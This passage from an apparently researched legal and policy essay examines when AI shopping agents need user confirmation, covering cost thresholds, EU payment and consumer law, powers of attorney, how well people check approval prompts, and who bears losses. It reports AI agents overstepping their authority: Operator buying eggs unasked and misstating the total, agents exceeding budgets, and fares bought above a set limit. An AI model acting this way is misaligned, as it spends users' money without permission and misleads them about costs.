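Suppose c is $0.50, about 30 seconds of her time at $60 an hour. Suppose also that 2% of purchases are wrong, that she loses 20% of the price of a wrong purchase to return postage and fees, and that she notices half of the mistakes. The threshold is then $0.50 / (0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5), or $250. The table shows how it changes with other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Threshold |
|---|---|
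| Starting figures | $250 |
| Nothing is recoverable (λ = 1) | $50 |
| Nothing is recoverable, and 10% of purchases are wrong | $10 |
| Nothing is recoverable, and the user notices one mistake in ten | $250 |
| Nothing is recoverable, and asking costs $3.50 | $350 |

Plausible inputs give results from $10 to $350, so the formula cannot produce a precise figure for a statute. It does show why confirming every purchase is wasteful. On the starting figures, a user whose agent makes 200 purchases a year at $40 each would lose $32 a year to mistakes. Confirming every purchase would save her $16 a year but take attention worth $100.

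The 10% figure in the table is plausible because it matches how often agents went over budget in the phone-shopping experiment that Gilbert + Tobin cite, though a buyer who goes over budget usually loses only the excess, not the whole price. In the fourth row, the threshold rises because the user notices fewer mistakes, so asking her prevents fewer of them. The mistakes still cost just as much, so a spending cap or a right to a refund would protect her better than another prompt. A later section covers how well people check.

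EU payment law already raises the threshold as the chance of a bad payment falls, as the formula does. Besides the €30 exemption, article 18 of the same regulation lets payment providers skip strong authentication for larger payments that look low-risk, if their overall fraud rate is low enough. For card payments, a provider can exempt up to €100 with a fraud rate of at most 0.13%, up to €250 at 0.06%, and up to €500 at 0.01%. Multiplying each amount by its rate gives about 13, 15 and 5 cents, so the rule is stricter for the largest payments. An equivalent for AI agents could give a higher threshold to providers whose agents seldom buy the wrong thing, but it would need a count of purchases that users didn't want, comparable to banks' counts of fraud reports, and nobody keeps one yet.

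### The flight again

Both fares in the flight example are non-refundable, so the $50 threshold applies, and the agent should have asked for confirmation in both variants. On the same assumptions, asking costs $0.50 and saves an average of $4.60 in variant A and $19 in variant B.

However, the formula would also make the agent ask about a non-refundable $390 fare, even though that is what the user wanted. That fare and the $460 one differ little in price, but the agent knows that the second exceeds her instruction. The 2% chance of a mistake is an average over all purchases, so it doesn't apply to one that visibly departs from what she said. Suppose she would mind the extra $60 half the time and would notice it half the time when asked. Asking then saves her $15 on average, far more than it costs. A sensible rule would therefore have the agent ask when a purchase exceeds a set amount or departs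 in any way from the user's instruction. Only the second trigger requires the agent to understand what she wrote.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists similar factors for deciding when to interrupt an agent. It recommends more scrutiny when the agent is unsure what the user meant or is doing something new, because both raise the chance of a mistake. But it classes all purchases as irreversible and always requires approval for them. That seems too strict for purchases the user can return, such as a box of coffee pods.

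In Variant B, the code that failed to apply the $500 limit may also fail to ask for confirmation if it controls that check, and no formula can fix this. The check is more reliable if a different system runs it, such as the user's bank or the separate consent screen in Google's AP2 protocol. Under the EU rules, a $1,900 payment is too large for either exemption described above, so her bank would normally ask her to approve it whatever the app did. The $460 payment is less than €500 and could go through without a check if the payment provider has a very low fraud rate. If the user had authenticated once beforehand and let the airline collect later payments itself, the bank might not ask in either case.

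### Asking earlier, and working while waiting

The formula assumes a single confirmation question, just before payment. Booking a trip takes many steps, and a user who spots the wrong airport only on the last screen has to send the agent back to the start. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and Gupta, 2025) presents a model that places confirmation points within a task to minimise the user's total time. The model is based on how eight people dealt with errors. They checked the result, found the fault, corrected it and had the agent redo the work. In a test where 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, the extra checks cut the time to complete a task by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

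The study measured time rather than money. Its participants were also already watching the agents, so its results apply less well to a user who is asleep or at work. An early check cannot replace the final one, because a user who approves the dates and airport at step three has not yet seen the fare. The agent might ask about the dates first and ask again only if the fare is above $400.

The last row of the table includes the expected cost of waiting for an answer. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the fare rises by $30 before the user replies, asking costs an extra $3 on average, and the threshold rises from $50 to $350. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) examines this trade-off for agents that can either keep searching for a solution or ask a busy human. In its worked example, the agent asks at once when the penalty for submitting a question is 1.5 units or less, after three failed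 searches when it is 8, and after six when it is 60. The agent also keeps searching while it waits, until five searches have failed.

A shopping agent could do the same by asking about the $460 fare while it keeps looking for one below $400, then withdrawing the question if it finds one. Where the airline allows it, the agent could also hold the seat for a few hours, which removes most of the downside of waiting. This is less risky than raising the threshold for everyone whose phone might be switched off.

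Providers may limit how often an agent can interrupt its users. The budget in *Ask Less, Ask Better* counts only discretionary questions. Confirmations required by a legal threshold should not count toward any such budget. Otherwise, an agent that had used up its questions on seat preferences and baggage could not ask the user to confirm the $1,900 fare.

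## Commitments that need confirmation whatever they cost

A confirmation threshold in dollars has no effect when an agent makes a free commitment, and such commitments can do a lot of harm. Midpage (2017) summarises a US case about two people who held powers of attorney, documents that let one person act for another. Each signed nursing-home admission papers for a relative, including an agreement to settle any claim about the resident's stay by arbitration, a private alternative to court. Signing cost nothing, but after both residents died and their estates sued for wrongful death and malpractice, the nursing-home company relied on the signatures to try to keep the claims out of court.

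A shopping agent may accept a similar clause whenever it clicks "I agree".

### Why price is a poor guide

The threshold formula treats the loss from a bad purchase as a share of its price. That works for a pair of shoes, but many commitments cost nothing at first or require the user to give up something other than money.

| Commitment | Price when the agent agrees | Legal way out | What the user may still lose |
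|---|---|---|---|
| Free trial that renews | Nothing | Cancel before it renews | Every payment until she notices |
| Waiver of the right to sue | Nothing | Usually none | The chance to go to court |
| Consent to data use | Nothing | Withdraw consent (EU law) | Control of data the company has already shared |
| Loan | Nothing, since money comes in | Withdraw within 14 days (EU law) | Interest, and the capital if the agent has spent it |
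| Non-refundable ticket | The fare | Usually none | The whole fare |

Payment caps also fail to catch most of these commitments. A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from taking out a loan, because the money flows to the user. A free trial that becomes a $15 monthly subscription costs $180 a year, but each payment is below most limits.

An agent may also be able to click on things its user never authorised. In *Delegating to Machines*, slides for a conference of privacy professionals, four lawyers (Mathews, Radke and colleagues, 2026) suggest that general authority to "buy groceries" may not cover consent to the use of sensitive data. Privacy laws often require consent to be specific and to come from the consumer, and it is an open question whether consent given through an agent qualifies.

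### The cost of undoing

Very few commitments are impossible to undo, so it is more useful to measure irreversibility by what the user would lose in undoing the act once she has noticed it. This includes money she doesn't get back, return postage, her time, and any harm that remains. Buying a $20 mug that costs $15 to post back is harder to undo, relative to its price, than buying a $1,000 laptop that the shop collects for free.

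Legal reversal means that the user has a right to end the contract and recover what she paid. Practical reversal means that she ends up roughly where she started. Either can exist without the other. A borrower in the EU can withdraw from a consumer loan within 14 days, but she has to repay the capital with interest, which is difficult if her agent has already spent the money. A concert-goer with no right to a refund might be able to resell her ticket at face value in ten minutes.

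Commitments usually become more expensive to undo over time. A subscription is cheap to undo on the first day and expensive after eight months, so a rule should account for how hard a commitment will be to undo when the user is likely to find out about it, not only at the moment of purchase. A purchase that she can cancel within 24 hours is easy to reverse if the agent tells her straight away, but not if she first sees it on her monthly card statement.

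### A list or a standard

A lawmaker can either list the acts that need confirmation or describe them in general terms.

Mathews and colleagues ask whether some acts should always require a human. Their candidates are forming contracts, verifying age, waiving legal rights, taking on financial commitments, accepting arbitration clauses, and consenting to marketing texts, cookies or the processing of sensitive data. A workable list would have to be much shorter, because "contract formation", taken literally, would cover every purchase, and requiring a human for cookie consent would interrupt the user on almost every website.

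Singapore chose a general standard. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, which the government launched in January 2026. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends that organisations "define significant checkpoints or action boundaries that require human approval". It suggests four kinds:

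- "high-stakes actions and decisions", such as editing sensitive data or doing something that may trigger liability
- "irreversible actions", such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments
- "outlier or atypical behaviour", such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

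Singapore's framework for agentic AI is guidance, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the digital ministry, MDDI. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for their agents. The framework does not settle whether a contract binds a user whose agent skipped an approval.

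A standard can cover acts that nobody thought to list, such as an agent publishing its user's home address to win a discount, but it leaves a lot to interpretation. IMDA counts payments as irreversible, yet elsewhere it describes a looser arrangement in which the agent needs approval only for critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. Each organisation has to decide which approach to use.

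A standard is also harder to build into software. A program can easily check whether a document contains an item on a list, at least when sellers label their terms in a common format. Deciding whether something is "high-stakes" usually takes a language model, and a model that has misread the user's instruction may misjudge the stakes as well. IMDA itself favors fixed limits on what an agent can do over instructions in its prompt, especially for riskier actions.

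In one of the framework's case studies, the enterprise software company Dayos applied the standard by scoring each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60% of requests alone, such as password resets. Another 30%, such as updates to the chart of accounts, need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

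Lawmakers could do something similar by writing a short list and letting a regulator add any act that meets the general standard. Sellers would then need to know only the list. The standard could still apply between the user and the provider, because the provider has her instructions and designed the agent.

### Older rules for grave acts

American law on powers of attorney already lists acts that need explicit permission. Under section 201 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute for the states, a representative may perform these acts "only if the power of attorney expressly grants the agent the authority" (Counsel Stack, *Utah § 75A-2-201*, 2026). They include making gifts, creating or revoking a trust, changing who receives a benefit after the principal's death, and passing the authority on to someone else. A general power to do everything the principal could do does not cover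 them.

The drafters chose the acts on the list because they put a person's property or estate plans at risk, regardless of the amount involved. A representative with general authority can sell the principal's house but can't make even a small gift. A sale at a fair price leaves the principal about as rich as before, while a gift brings in nothing.

According to a prefatory note to the act, published by the Maine Legislature, banks and others must accept a valid power of attorney, and in exchange they need not investigate the representative. The stricter rules on granting dangerous powers are among the safeguards that replace an investigation. The same arrangement would suit sellers who deal with AI agents, since they could accept ordinary orders without inquiry and check for express permission only in a few cases.

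Section 201 also restricts self-dealing. Unless the document says otherwise, a representative who is not the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant cannot use the power to give herself an interest in the principal's property. A list for AI agents could similarly include anything the agent buys from its own provider, such as an upgrade to the provider's premium plan.

However, an express grant is advance consent, perhaps given years before the act. If the same rule applied to AI agents, a provider could collect every grant with a single tick on the sign-up screen. Requiring confirmation each time would be safer for waivers and loans.

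A US state that writes such a list also has to be careful with arbitration. In the nursing-home case, Kentucky's highest court had refused to enforce the arbitration agreements because the powers of attorney did not expressly allow the representatives to give up their principals' access to the courts. The Supreme Court rejected that rule 7–1, according to SCOTUSblog's *Kindred Nursing Centers Limited Partnership v. Clark* (2017), because it singled out arbitration agreements for worse treatment, contrary to the Federal Arbitration Act. A state law requiring human confirmation only for arbitration clauses would probably fail for the same reason, though Congress could pass such a law. A state rule covering many kinds of waiver might survive, unless a court decided that arbitration was the real target.

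Another old rule, which lawyers call the equal dignities rule, depends on the form the contract must take. Under section 2309 of FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2025), a person can authorise someone orally for most purposes, but authority to make a contract that the law requires to be in writing must itself be in writing.

A writing requirement can defeat even apparent authority. In *McGirr v. Gulf Oil Corp* (1974, Counsel Stack), the plaintiff claimed that Marks could grant service-station leases for Gulf. The court thought that Gulf had made Marks appear to have that power, and that an oral one-year lease from him would have bound the company. The plaintiff still lost because the lease he claimed had to be in writing and Marks had no written authority. A confirmation rule with the same force would protect a user even against a seller who had good reason to trust her agent.

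Later approval has to meet the same requirement. Stimmel Law, a California firm, cites a case in which a principal's spoken approval could not validate a deed that her representative had signed without written authority. For AI agents, this would mean that a user does not adopt a loan merely by failing to complain about it. She would have to approve it on the same kind of screen that the agent should have shown her beforehand.

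The writing requirement would add little protection, because users already type most of their instructions and American law generally treats an electronic record as a writing. Typing "Sort out my car finance" would satisfy the requirement, but the user would still need a chance to see the particular loan.

### What EU consumers can already undo

EU law reduces the need for confirmation by making many purchases easy to reverse. Under the *Consumer Rights Directive* (2011), a consumer who buys online generally has 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason, so she doesn't have to prove that her agent made a mistake. The period starts when goods arrive or, for services, when the parties make the contract.

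If an agent buys €80 shoes in the wrong size, the shop has to refund the price and standard delivery, though it can wait until the shoes are on their way back. The consumer normally pays the return postage, any extra she chose to pay for faster delivery, and any loss in value if she did more than try the shoes on. Services can cost more to undo. A consumer who asked for a €300, 30-day course to start immediately and withdraws after ten days owes about €100.

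The right has exceptions, and several of them would make good entries on a list of acts that need confirmation:

- hotel rooms, car rental, catering and leisure services for a specific date or period
- goods made to the consumer's specifications
- goods that spoil quickly
- goods or services whose price follows the financial markets.

Passenger transport is outside the withdrawal rules altogether, so they don't cover flights.

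A consumer can also give up the right to cancel. If she buys a film to stream, she loses that right once the film starts, provided that she expressly agreed to an immediate start, acknowledged the loss, and received the seller's confirmation. An agent that agrees to this for her turns a purchase she could have undone into one she can't. Agreeing adds nothing to the price, so a price threshold would never catch it, and it therefore belongs on the list of commitments that always need confirmation.

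The directive also extends the withdrawal period by up to 12 months if the seller fails to tell the consumer about the right to withdraw. If an agent orders through a programming interface, it isn't clear whether telling the agent counts as telling the consumer. Sellers could avoid the problem by e-mailing the consumer directly.

EU law now also requires a button for withdrawing from online contracts. Busch raises the possibility of a software equivalent, a "withdrawal API", which would let an agent cancel contracts it made by mistake. This would make contracts much easier for consumers to reverse in practice. It might also encourage agents to order five jackets and return four, at the sellers' expense.

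### Whether an agent can press the order button

The EU's rule on order buttons, which also covers flights, requires the button to say "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. Inside Privacy's *CJEU Clarifies Online Order Buttons Must Indicate That the Consumer Is Assuming* describes a tenant who ordered a service from an agency using a button that didn't mention payment, although the contract stated the fee. The Court of Justice ruled on 30 May 2024 that the button itself must make the duty to pay explicit (Baldari, 2024).

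Whether an AI agent can press the button is unsettled, but the directive's wording and the Court's strictness suggest that the consumer has to press it herself. The directive's definition of a trader includes someone who acts through another person, but its definition of a consumer has no such wording.

But the directive leaves general contract law to the member states, and it would be odd if a consumer could not ask her brother to order a book for her. A state that accepts the brother's click could also accept a click by software. If the agent uses an ordinary website, the seller also has a reasonable argument, because it labelled the button correctly and may have had no way to know that no human was looking. That argument is much weaker for orders through a programming interface, where the seller knows there is no screen.

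An exception to the equal dignities rule offers a sensible middle course. According to Underwood Law, another California firm, the rule doesn't apply to someone who only signs the principal's name mechanically. If the user has approved the exact flight and price, with a clear warning that she will have to pay, the agent's click is similarly mechanical and should count as her acceptance. If she approved only a budget and a destination, the agent chose the contract, and its click is poor evidence that she accepted that particular debt.

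The United Kingdom has a similar rule. According to CMS's *AI shopping agents*, the duty falls on the retailer and not directly on the agent's provider, but a provider whose design prevents retailers from complying may still risk breaking the law on unfair commercial practices. For the EU, Busch wants the planned Digital Fairness Act to settle how an agent can satisfy the button rule.

### The $460 ticket

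In variant A, the agent bought a nonrefundable fare for $60 more than the user asked it to spend. She loses at most $60 if she takes the flight, but she may lose all $460 if she cancels.

Even a non-refundable ticket can be reversible for a short time. Under a US Department of Transportation rule adopted in 2011, airlines must either hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or allow free cancellation for 24 hours, if the booking is made at least a week before departure. Where the airline offers cancellation, the agent could buy the ticket and tell the user immediately. For a flight tomorrow, the agent would have to ask first. EU law gives passengers no general right to cancel, so in the EU the agent should ask first however far off the flight is.

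If a list included non-refundable travel, the agent would have to ask before buying the $460 ticket, even though its settings allowed $500. It would also have to ask about the $390 ticket, as it would under the threshold formula. The cheapest fares are often non-refundable, so users would soon tire of the question. One remedy, suggested by Section 201, is to let the user expressly permit the listed act for one task. If she writes "non-refundable is fine, up to $400", the agent can buy the $390 ticket without asking but has to ask about the $460 one.

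The airline knows that its fare is non-refundable, so it could be required to check for a signed approval or permission for every such fare, whatever the price. If it skipped the check, the law could release the customer from the $460 ticket, although the inside rule alone would bind her. The law should require her to object promptly once she learns of the ticket, so that she can't use a missing approval to cancel for free whenever she likes.

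## How well people check what an agent asks them to approve

A confirmation rule protects the user only if she reads the question and refuses the purchases she doesn't want. The threshold formula assumed that she would notice half of the mistakes, which was a guess. Most of the data on how people respond to these requests comes from software developers, whose AI agents ask for permission far more often than a shopping agent would.

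### Approval prompts in coding

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works directly on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

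People who check carefully can still have a high approval rate. If 2% of an agent's purchases are wrong, a user who checks every one perfectly will approve 98%. Measuring attention requires planting a mistake and counting how many people catch it.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid participants. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 participants (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The participants were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, 13.6% is far below the 50% used in the formula.

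*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read permission requests carefully.

People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user. They seem to switch from approving each step to watching for trouble. That suits code, which a developer can usually restore from an earlier version, but it doesn't suit buying a non-refundable ticket, because stepping in after the purchase is too late.

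These figures don't apply directly to shopping. A shopper may see three requests a week instead of a hundred a day, a price is easier to read than a line of code, and the money is her own. The decline in attention over a long session probably matters little to someone who books two flights a year, but it could matter a lot to an office manager whose agent orders supplies all day.

### How shoppers respond

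*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Of the 34 participants who had to approve every action, 35% accepted $12 travel insurance they had not requested, and 32% accepted a $25 airport lounge pass.

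About two-thirds refused each purchase, which makes one half look reasonable for a short series of clearly worded requests. Some of those who accepted may have thought insurance was a good idea. On the other hand, nobody was spending real money, and the session took about 11 minutes, which is hardly long enough to get tired.

A provider that earns commission on travel insurance would benefit from selling it to 35% of its customers. Those customers would find it hard to argue later that the agent had exceeded its authority, because each of them had approved the purchase.

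### Inattention and the threshold

If the chance of noticing a mistake falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the $250 threshold rises to $1,250. The table also gives the threshold at the measured rates, with the formula's other starting figures unchanged.

| Chance of noticing | Where it comes from | Threshold if 20% of the price is lost | Threshold if nothing is recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Shoppers refusing the $12 insurance | $192 | $38 |
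| 50% | The original assumption | $250 | $50 |
| 13.6% | All of the coding testers | $919 | $184 |
| 10% | An inattentive user | $1,250 | $250 |
| 5% | Coding testers after 50 or more prompts | $2,500 | $500 |

Asking may also take less time than the 30 seconds used in the formula. Participants in Yan's study took about eight seconds per decision. At eight seconds and a 65% chance of noticing, the $250 threshold drops to about $50, although a real interruption also breaks the user's concentration.

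A bigger problem is that the formula treats attention as fixed, when the threshold affects it. Suppose an office agent makes 10 purchases a week at $400 and 90 at $20. As before, 2% are wrong, and none of the money spent on those can be recovered. If the agent asks only about the large purchases and the manager catches half of the mistakes, asking saves an average of $40 a week. If it asks about all 100 and she catches only one mistake in ten, asking saves $11.60. That drop in attention is assumed, and it is steeper than the one Anthropic measured. But if her attention fell in the same proportion as the testers' did, from 17% to 5%, asking about everything would still save only about $17.

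### Mistakes that a prompt can and cannot reveal

Shopping agents' error rates depend heavily on the task. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents a page of eight products, only one of which met a stated budget, colour or brand. The newest models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, made almost no errors.

Agents did worse when they had to bargain. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over 50 products, with five budgets for each product. The buyer's agent agreed to a price above its budget in 0.36% to 11.76% of cases, depending on the model, and only when the budget was below the retail price. Both studies used models that are now well out of date.

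Agents still struggle with more complicated shopping. The tasks in *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) require agents to fill a basket within a budget, using coupons, some of which can't be combined. The best of 22 agent configurations succeeded at 61.2% of the 291 tasks. Failing a task doesn't necessarily mean overspending, so this result isn't comparable with the 10% overspending rate in the phone-shopping experiment. Still, a single error rate of 2% is probably too high for one item with a clear price limit and much too low for a complicated basket.

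A user can spot a price above her budget on a confirmation screen, but she has little chance of spotting that the agent chose a product for a bad reason. The estimates by Allouah and colleagues imply that Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row of the page as an identical one in the bottom row. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference. When a seller's AI program rewrote a product description to appeal to shopping agents, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying.

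The user sees only a decent product within her budget. She can't tell, however carefully she reads, that the agent might have picked another one if the page had been arranged differently.

Some overpayments would be easier to catch. Zhu and colleagues found that some agents paid more than the retail price after the seller persuaded them to reveal a generous budget. The user would have a good chance of noticing this if the approval screen showed the retail price next to the agreed one.

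### The $31.43 eggs

Confirmation also fails when the agent doesn't ask for it. OpenAI designed Operator, an early agent that could use websites, to request confirmation before any purchase. In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. In his account, which the NZ Herald reprinted, he logged in to grocery services where his credit cards were saved so that Operator could search them.

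Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then went to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. Fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. Fowler had not told Operator to buy anything, and he learned of the purchase from an alert on his phone. OpenAI said Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that the company was introducing stricter confirmation requirements.

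OpenAI later combined Operator with its research tool to make ChatGPT agent. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* is an interview with the agent's developers. ChatGPT Wallet now requires a fingerprint or face scan, which is a stronger safeguard than relying on the model to request confirmation because software can't supply either one.

Even if Operator had asked, Fowler might have approved the wrong price. Operator reported the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout page hid some of the fees. The price on a confirmation screen should therefore come from the seller, as it can under Google's AP2 protocol, rather than from the agent's reading of the page.

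### Compulsory checks on payments

EU fraud figures are the closest thing to large-scale evidence that a compulsory check can work. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, uses data from payment firms across the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It reports that card payments within the area in 2024 had twice the fraud rate if they went through without the compulsory check, called strong customer authentication. For card payments to recipients outside the area, where the law may not require the check, the rate without it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments.

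These comparisons are observational. Many payments are exempt from the check because they carry little risk, so the check may be more effective than the figures suggest. But thieves with stolen card numbers also look for shops that don't check, which moves some fraud to unchecked payments without reducing the total. Among credit transfers, those with strong authentication had the higher fraud rate, which the EBA and ECB attribute to banks using the check mainly for larger and riskier transfers.

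Catching an agent's mistake is harder than stopping a thief. A thief fails the check because he doesn't have the customer's phone or fingerprint, so the customer doesn't have to notice anything. In variant B, the user has both and can approve the $1,900 fare as easily as a $390 one. A compulsory check would have stopped Operator from buying eggs without asking, but it doesn't ensure that users read what they approve.

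Scams are a closer comparison because the deceived customer authorises the payment herself. Their share of the value of fraudulent credit transfers rose from 65% in 2023 to 74% in 2024. The EBA (2025) says that strong authentication still works against the fraud it was designed for, but that countering the manipulation of payers will require new approaches. An agent's honest mistake should be easier to catch than a scam, since nobody is pressing the user to hurry.

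### Asking less often

Research on ignored warnings long predates AI agents. Felt and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* (2012) that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permission requests when installing it. Some browser warnings worked much better. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users clicked past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. The connection warnings were often false alarms, which probably taught people to ignore them.

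This suggests that agents should ask less often, though the evidence so far is mixed. Yan gave a second group of participants an AI reviewer that approved some actions itself. The reviewer cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 and referred all seven unrequested actions to the user. Participants approved 46% of those seven actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action themselves.

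A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or make the agent ask. This group saw about 11 prompts on average but blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, while the first group blocked 60%. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules rarely allowed or blocked an action automatically. They may also have assumed that any request they saw had already passed some kind of test. Each participant saw at most 18 prompts, so the study provides little evidence about fatigue over a long day.

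The AI reviewer identified every unrequested action, and people still let nearly half of them through. When a purchase clearly breaks a limit, as the $1,900 fare does, software that refuses it outright may be safer than software that asks for approval. But automated checks also miss things. In the test Anthropic published in March, its check let through 17% of 52 actions, taken from real sessions, in which the agent had gone too far.

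An agent can also ask less often by reusing earlier approvals. EU law lets customers put a payee on a trusted list, after which the bank may skip strong authentication. Fraud on these transfers is rare but more common than on credit transfers overall, according to the EBA and ECB. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) proposes a more cautious version that applies an approval to later actions only within set limits. For example, approving a $20 order of coffee pods could cover repeat orders from the same seller at up to the same price. The paper's user study had only 16 participants, too few to show whether people would catch more mistakes.

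Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a technical command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

### Summaries, pauses and defaults

Clearer wording may partly explain why Yan's participants refused unwanted purchases much more often than Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. Yan described every action in plain language, including the amount and the recipient. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show how much the wording helped.

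People may also check more carefully when an agent summarises the whole task for approval. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users often reject a plan because they want a different one, but this still suggests that they read the plans. Someone booking a holiday would probably look more closely at one screen showing the flights, the hotel and the total price than at five separate approval requests.

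Evidence for delays comes from a different kind of decision. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways of making 199 people think before accepting an AI system's advice, including making them wait for it. The methods made people follow bad advice less often, but participants rated the most effective ones lowest. A 30-second pause might be acceptable before booking a $1,900 flight, but it would frustrate someone trying to get a taxi.

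Many users will keep the settings they are given, so the provider's default confirmation threshold will be the one that applies to many shoppers. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically. Many more employees took part, and a large share of them kept the contribution rate and investment fund that the company had chosen. But people will switch off a default that interrupts them too often. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting with permission checks switched off.

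## Who bears the loss between user, seller and provider

Many disputes over agents' purchases will involve no theft. FBT Gibbons calls the typical case "misauthorized" commerce, in which the user delegated something to a genuine agent and the seller relied on ordinary signals, but the user never wanted what the agent bought. The firm's examples include groceries from the wrong shop at a much higher price and a non-refundable fare for someone who expected more flexibility. By the time anyone complains, the groceries may have been delivered or the plane may have left with the seat empty.

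If the contract binds the user, she bears the loss, on the ground that she chose the agent. If the law releases her, there is no contract, so she returns what she received and the seller refunds the price. The seller then has goods to resell, or has provided a service that cannot be returned. The provider, which built or runs the agent, pays only if another rule requires it to compensate the user or the seller.

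Even where such a rule exists, it matters whether the contract binds the user. If it does, she has to pursue the provider, and otherwise the seller has to. Whoever holds the claim loses out when the provider is bankrupt or hard to sue. An airline can pay a lawyer to recover $1,900 and may have a hundred similar claims against the same company, while a traveller with one ticket will probably give up.

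### The agent's warranty of authority

Under long-established law, a human agent who makes a contract on behalf of another person (the principal) implicitly promises the other side that she has the authority to do so. This promise is called the warranty of authority. If she lacks authority and the principal is not bound, she must compensate the other side, even if she honestly believed she had permission.

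In the leading English case, *Collen v Wright* (1857), a land agent signed an agreement to lease out a farm for twelve and a half years. The owner had not authorised a lease that long and refused to grant it. The would-be tenant sued the owner and lost, then recovered his losses, including the cost of the failed lawsuit, from the agent's estate.

The American Law Institute's Restatement contains the same rule, but the agent owes nothing if the principal later adopts the contract, if the agent gave notice that she was making no such promise, or if the other side knew she lacked authority.

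Countries differ on how much an agent owes if she makes a contract without authority. In the United States, the other side can claim what it expected to gain from the contract. Under section 179 of the German Civil Code, an agent who did not know that she lacked authority owes only what the other side lost by relying on her authority.

The American and German measures can give very different amounts. Suppose the law releases the user in variant B after a day, and the airline resells the seat for $600. The airline expected $1,900, so the American measure gives it $1,300. Without the agent's order, it would eventually have cut the price and sold the seat for $700. The order therefore left it $100 worse off, and the German measure gives it that amount.

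### Whether the provider should give the warranty

Unlike the land agent, a program can't be sued. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI and agency law, rejects the idea that software could be a "subagent" that the provider appoints to help its customer. A subagent must be personally liable to the customer and put the customer's interests ahead of the provider's, and software can do neither reliably. That leaves the provider as the legal agent, as Stern and Greenwood also suggest, and the paper proposes making the provider fully responsible for what the software does.

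If courts accepted that, the warranty might apply without a new statute. Through its software, the provider would have told the airline that it was buying for the user. If the user turned out not to be bound, the provider would owe the airline compensation, just as the land agent's estate did.

This would make it fairer to release users whose agents malfunction. An innocent seller would still lose the sale but would have a claim against the company responsible for the fault. The warranty would add nothing where the user is bound anyway, as she would be in variant B under UNCITRAL's article 8. It also wouldn't help an airline that received the $500 limit with the order and ignored it, because the airline knew the agent lacked authority.

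One reason for caution is that the warranty would make a provider liable for every purchase its customers could disown, even if it charges them only a few dollars a month or nothing. A human broker who takes that risk usually earns a commission on the deal.

It may also be unclear which company is the provider. One firm may train the model, another host it and a third add the tools that let it shop. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that spreading responsibility along such a chain makes it very hard to prove who caused a mistake, and that making every firm in the chain liable would include some with little control over the result. A simpler rule would place liability on the company that presents the agent's credential to the seller, because the seller can identify that company. That company could then use its contracts to recover the loss from its suppliers.

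Some users will run an agent on their own computers, without a provider. The user herself would then give the warranty, which is much the same as binding her to the contract.

### What the supplier owes under the European rules

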